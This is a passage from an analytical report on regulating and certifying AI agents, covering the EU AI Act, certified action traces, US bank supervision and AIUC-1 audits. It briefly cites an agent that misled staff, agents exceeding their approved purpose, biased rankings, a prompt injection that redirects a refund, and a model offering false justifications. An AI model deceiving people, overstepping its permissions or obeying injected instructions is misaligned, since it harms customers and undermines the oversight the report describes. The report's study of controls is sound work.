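Even if the ranking agent could only read applications and write a list, it might still put most of the women at the bottom. Software could hide applicants' names and stop the agent from sending rejections, but it could not guarantee a fair ranking. The provider would need to test the rankings for accuracy and bias, though such tests have limits.

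### Does the Act suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues place more of the blame on the law. They argue that the Act assumes that systems have clear bounds, that their risks are stable, and that responsibility can be divided between clearly defined roles. They consider all three assumptions fragile for agents that adapt and act by themselves. They also find accuracy, consistency and robustness poor measures of whether an agent does its job, though robustness comes closest. They think the oversight rules are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

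The Act is somewhat flexible about systems that change. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment, it requires risk management throughout a system's life, and it allows planned changes. But it assumes that the provider can describe the system's purpose and the planned changes in advance. That is reasonable for recruitment, because an employer that can't tell whether its agent has started to penalise older applicants should not be using it to rank candidates.

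The criticism is stronger for general-purpose agents. If a provider properly excludes high-risk uses, most of the Act's obligations do not apply to its agent, however much damage the agent could do in other uses. Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents are not necessarily high-risk. The vending-machine agent in their opening example lost money and misled staff, but Annex III does not list running a shop as a high-risk use. An agent that deletes a small firm's accounts while tidying its files might also fall outside the high-risk rules.

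### Later deadlines and missing standards

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The rules for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

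High-risk systems released before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore start using a ranking agent in November 2027 and remain outside the rules for some time. It is unclear how the rules would treat an agent whose behaviour drifts without a redesign. If replacing the model counts as a significant design change, many agents would soon lose this exemption.

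One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, the detailed technical documents meant to make general requirements specific. Authorities presume that a provider who follows these standards complies with the requirements they cover. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The new deadlines for the high-risk rules are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

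The quality management standard helps a provider organise its work and keep records, but it does not set how accurate a ranking agent should be or where its permissions should be enforced. Those questions fall under the unfinished standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues describe the standards as interdependent, so following only one is not enough. They also warn against relying on ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that companies can be certified against, because it addresses risks to the company, while the Act addresses risks to other people.

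Providers may comply without harmonised standards, but they must then justify their own methods. Nannini and colleagues found no dedicated guidance on agents from the EU's AI Office as of early 2026. Uuk reports that members of the Act's Advisory Forum were still discussing whether to make agents one of its topics when they met on 16 November.

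## Who answers for an agent's actions, and who can vouch for it?

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on an agent's provider, but several companies may have helped create the agent. Suppose one company trained the model behind a bank's refund agent, a second built the agent, and the bank connected it to its accounts. If the agent sends a $35 refund to a stranger, the bank will want to prevent another such payment, work out how this one happened and establish who is responsible.

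A system can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others. An enforcement layer that compares account numbers would have prevented the payment, but if it keeps no records, the bank can't later show why it allowed some other payment. A complete log would help the bank reconstruct what happened, though only after the money had been sent. Laws and contracts determine who must compensate whom, whichever of these tools the bank uses.

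Architectural separation therefore mainly helps prevent violations, and only of rules that software can check. It also makes an agent's actions easier to reconstruct, because every action passes through one place where software can record it. It does not assign responsibility, though its records may help a court or supervisor do so.

### Certified traces

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proposes a record made before an agent acts, whereas an ordinary log lists what the agent has already done. The agent first submits a trace, which is a structured plan of the steps it intends to take, with the evidence, approvals and credentials they require. A separate checker compares the trace with the policy, then issues a certificate, rejects the trace, or passes it to a person or a stronger checker. Other software carries out only certified traces and records what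 happened.

The checker may be a policy engine, an auditor or an employee, but it can't be the model that proposed the trace, because a model can generate a fluent explanation of why an action is allowed even when it isn't.

For the bank's original $35 case, in which a customer paid the same overdraft fee twice, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | The refund agent, working for the complaints team, with permission to refund account fees |
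| Evidence | Ledger references for both overdraft charges |
| Policy | Version 14 of the refund rules, in force since 1 October |
| Limits | $35 refunded on a $35 fee |
| Approval | None needed below $50 |
| Outcome | Payment reference and time, and confirmation that the payment matched the plan |

An auditor could use this record to find out who authorised the refund, on what evidence and under which rules. They could also rerun the enforcement layer's decision on the recorded facts and get the same answer, because that layer is conventional software. Rerunning the model might produce a different proposal. The record shows why the bank's systems allowed the payment, but it does not prove that the customer was entitled to the money, because the agent may have relied on a false story.

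Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove that if the checker never certifies a forbidden trace, and the system executes only certified traces, every trace it executes is permitted. This follows almost immediately from the definitions. The difficult part is building a checker that never makes that mistake and ensuring that the agent then follows its plan. If a tool returns something unexpected, the system has to halt, undo the action or request help.

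They also give a formula for how much of an agent's work gets through:

y = 1 − g − m + u

Here y is the share of proposals that the checker certifies, g is the share that break the policy, m is the share that are permitted but not certified, and u is the share that break the policy but are certified. If g is 10%, m is 5% and u is 1%, the checker certifies 86% of proposals. Wrong certificates raise this figure, so a bank that judged its checker by the share of proposals it certified could mistake a dangerous checker for an efficient one.

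Certificates can also go out of date. An employee might approve a $60 refund to one account, and the agent might then change the account number. Liu Yanglet and colleagues would tie each approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact trace and give it a time limit, so the changed trace would need a new approval. A certificate should also name the version of the policy it relied on. To keep costs down, they suggest six levels of certification, from simple logging for actions with no outside effect to external review for actions that could cause very large losses.

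The records create a privacy problem, because a trace that proves the agent handled data properly may contain that data. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a fact about data without revealing the data. Liu Yanglet and colleagues present all this as a formal framework, not a finished system.

### Three companies and one mistake

A good record can show what went wrong, but the companies may still disagree about whose fault it was. The model maker knows how it trained the model and when it plans to change it. The agent provider controls the prompts and the software that calls the tools. The bank knows its customers and its fee rules, and decides what the agent is allowed to access. Each could prevent some mistakes that the other two could not.

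| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | What the record needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| A new model misreads the fee schedule | The model maker, if it gave no notice; otherwise whoever should have retested the agent | Model version and notice of the change |
| A hidden instruction changes the recipient | The agent provider, if its software let a complaint supply the account number | Where each value came from |
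| The agent applies last year's fees | The bank, which maintains the schedule | Version of the schedule |
| An employee approves an obviously wrong refund | The bank, or the agent provider if its screen hid the recipient | What the employee saw |

These are judgements about who could have acted, and a court applying the law or a contract might reach different ones. But any sound judgement would be hard to reach without the entries in the last column. Liu Yanglet and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can assign liability meaningfully if the evidence of who authorised an action is gone.

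The companies can agree on some of this beforehand. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, advises banks to write a "delegation of authority" into their contracts with agent providers. In its example, a customer service agent may answer account enquiries and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims. The contract should also state which data and tools the agent may use and exactly when it must stop and ask a person. The parties might agree that only serious breaches lead to compensation, but the provider should still report minor ones.

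Many existing contracts do not cover these matters. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that a supplier may add AI features or change a model while the bank's contractual protections stay the same. It suggests an addendum covering changes, incident reports, audit rights and liability, including for AI companies further down the supply chain.

A contract can move the cost of a mistake from the bank to a supplier, but only if the supplier can pay. If it can't, insurance may not cover the loss. According to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. A contract between companies also doesn't help a customer whose refund has gone missing work out which of them to complain to. Both the customer and the bank's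 supervisors will go to the bank.

### What the US guidance on models asked for

Bank supervisors mostly examine the firm rather than approve its software. From 2011, the main US guidance on how banks should control their models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. It was written for quantitative models, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Banks were to check that a model's design made sense, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. They also needed "effective challenge", critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them corrected.

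Some of this transfers easily to the refund agent. An independent reviewer could test its enforcement layer and question each refund rule. Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but no later event shows whether a complaint deserved a refund, so the bank would have to pay employees to judge a sample of complaints.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced the 2011 text jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the main ideas but applies them more flexibly. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

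The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote, and their only stated reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The consultancy Protiviti (2026) argues that neither version suits such systems, because the 2011 text was implicitly written for fairly transparent statistical models and agents pose risks beyond those of models.

The revised definition of a model also excludes software that only follows fixed rules. Both halves of the refund agent therefore fall outside SR 26-2, the language model because it is generative and the enforcement layer because it is deterministic. If the agent consulted a conventional statistical score for fraud risk, examiners would still have model guidance for that score, but not for the agent itself.

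The agent is still subject to supervision. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The agencies can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices", and existing rules on suppliers, cybersecurity and the treatment of customers still apply. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. American Banker criticises this approach for leaving bankers to work out many of the answers themselves.

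In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". There was no sign of it by early December. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC mentions agentic AI in that request and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from well-controlled experiments.

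### A framework for examiners

The OCC, one of the three agencies, partly filled the gap on its own on 4 November. Its new framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". It gives them material written specifically for agents, but it creates no new requirements and banks do not have to assess themselves against it.

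The framework starts with the system's purpose. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a bank may document what the system is and is not for, which data it may access and when a person must step in. The bank may state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". An examiner may treat any action outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the action was reasonable. If the refund agent waived next month's fee for a customer in difficulty, the bank might be pleased with the result but still have to explain why the agent was able to do it.

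The OCC thus favours a narrow claim, as medical and aviation authorities do. The bank could make such a claim for its refund agent but not for a general-purpose agent.

The OCC also ties controls to consequences rather than to how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative risk tiers. The lowest contains tools that people fully control and that handle no sensitive data, and the highest contains partly or fully autonomous systems that could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. The OCC attaches no fixed controls to any tier.

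Several other parts of the framework address the weaknesses of agents. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary, or whose behaviour changes with new prompts and models. Examiners may also ask whether the people who oversee an agent have the information and practical ability to intervene. National Law Review adds that banks should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and having procedures for suspending it and reversing the damage. Certified traces would work well as those records.

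The framework also covers agents that the bank does not run. Mayer Brown explains that the OCC identifies "channel risk" from other companies' agents that reach a bank through its normal channels. FedScoop reports that US lawmakers have raised concerns about outside agents taking unauthorised actions in people's accounts. The bank can check that such an agent has valid credentials and stays within the account's limits, but not whether the customer wanted the payment.

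The framework could prove weak in practice because it is for examiners and consists largely of things a bank "may" do. But supervisors can influence banks just by asking questions. In October, before the framework came out, the three US agencies were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they audit agents' decisions and how they would shut an agent down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in the Khaleej Times.

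### Different emphases abroad

The consultancy CRA (2026) says countries increasingly differ in how they approach the risks of models and AI. For example, the Reuters story reports that while the US agencies were asking about control over agents, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The two central banks were concerned that rapid advances in AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected.

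Good recovery plans limit the damage from an attack or failure that nobody predicted, including one that starts at another company. They do less for a customer whose data an agent has already disclosed. Limits on agents can prevent that disclosure but help less with unpredicted problems or those that start elsewhere, so a bank needs both. The supervisors may differ more in emphasis than in principle.

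The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, consulted in 2026 on twelve "sound practices" for adopting AI. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* praises the FSB for recognising that some agent actions may be impossible to remedy and that people cannot monitor every decision in real time. The FSB suggests that monitoring agents may require help from another AI. GOLDAi objects that a monitoring AI still only supervises behaviour and does not settle what authorises an action.

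GOLDAi would require the institution to make an explicit "determination" before any consequential action takes effect, and to keep a record of it that a reviewer can replay. In effect, this is architectural separation with certified traces, presented as a standard for supervisors.

GOLDAi's best evidence is one of the FSB's own case studies, in which an agent at a bank proposes rules for detecting fraud and the bank's analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. GOLDAi argues that separation is therefore compatible with better performance. That is a fair conclusion for fraud rules, since analysts can study a single rule that will then apply to many payments. The example is weaker evidence for work in which people would have to approve each case, because they tend to become careless.

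In a working paper attached to the response, GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, describes a working implementation but does not claim to compare it with other designs. Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent. The argument for keeping authority outside the model depends on being able to turn a bank's obligations into rules that software can read, not on GOLDAi's product. This is feasible for refund limits but much harder for fair treatment.

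### A private certificate for agents

With so little official guidance, companies that sell agents have started looking for private certificates to show their customers. The best-known is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents.

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The tests include thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents, according to the auditing firm Schellman (2026). A separate auditor gathers evidence, including from the agent's code, configuration and logs, and writes a report. A full audit takes place every year, and AIUC repeats technical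 tests every quarter.

The accounting firm KPMG obtained a certificate in August for aIQ Capture, an agentic platform it developed (KPMG, 2026). The platform went through more than 900 technical tests for prompt injection, invented information and other risks. Passing every test would not establish a failure rate under the 3/n rule, because testers choose adversarial scenarios for their difficulty rather than sampling real use at random.

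The quarterly retests are a sensible response to behavioural drift, and they are more frequent than many conventional audits. But a supplier could still replace a model the day after a retest and leave the new version untested for three months.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which agent, tools and data flows it covers. Some controls on safety and social effects also involve judgement, and a company may be able to satisfy them with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which version the auditor examined and ask for the latest quarterly retest results.

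### Who checks the checkers?

AIUC also accredits the auditors. Sensiba, an accounting firm, received provisional accreditation in the summer, joining five other firms, including BDO and Grant Thornton. It then audited Cresta, a customer service platform, while AIUC observed, and received full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026).

AIUC thus writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance that the certificates help companies qualify for. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. The company seeking a certificate also chooses its auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

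AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. A rating agency had no comparable stake in its ratings, but this incentive applies only to losses the insurance covers. If the refund agent treated some customers unfairly and none of them claimed compensation, AIUC would lose nothing. An insurer can also profit from agents that fail fairly often if its premiums are high enough. Its incentive is therefore to estimate insured losses accurately, which only partly overlaps with protecting the public.

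In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the well-established American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used type of report in which an accountant examines a service company's general controls. The new offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to the Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

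The partnership gives AIUC-1 more credibility and brings in a profession with long experience of auditing, but it does not by itself remove the conflict of interest. Sensiba's November announcement, about two weeks later, still named AIUC as both the accrediting body and the company that conducts the technical tests.

### Certifying the management instead

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, divides these roles more conventionally. A company applies to a certification body, which is accredited by a separate organisation. In the United States, that organisation may be ANAB, which accredited the certification body Schellman. Certification bodies profit from issuing certificates, but they do not judge their own competence to do so. Companies still pay for their own certification.

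However, AARC-360's *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026) explains that the standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning how the organisation manages AI risks, oversight and transparency. A company could have excellent procedures for reviewing incidents and still sell an agent that is vulnerable to a simple prompt injection.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who does the work | Who oversees the auditors |
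|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent | AIUC tests the agent and an auditor reviews the evidence | AIUC |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | An accreditation body such as ANAB |
| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls | An accounting firm | The AICPA governs the scheme |

The certificate with the most independent oversight therefore provides the least direct evidence about an agent's behaviour. Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001.

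A public body could eventually supply a neutral standard for the agents themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already publishes a general framework for managing AI risk, but it is guidance and offers no direct route to certification. Sprung notes that financial firms have adapted it into a version with 230 control objectives, which is not binding either. In 2026 NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which encourages industry to develop voluntary standards for agents and supports work on their security and identity, but does not certify products. Agreed ways to identify an agent and the person it acts for would make certified traces more useful across companies.

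For now, a certificate can save the bank some work when it chooses a supplier. If an AIUC-1 report shows how the agent handled hundreds of attempted prompt injections, the bank can concentrate on other tests. The report will not cover the bank's own fee rules or a refund tool that the bank adds later. SR 26-2 allows outside parties to validate the conventional models that banks buy, but each bank remains responsible for managing its own risks. A bank that took the same approach to agents would treat the certificate as one piece of evidence and still test the finished refund agent on its own customers' complaints.
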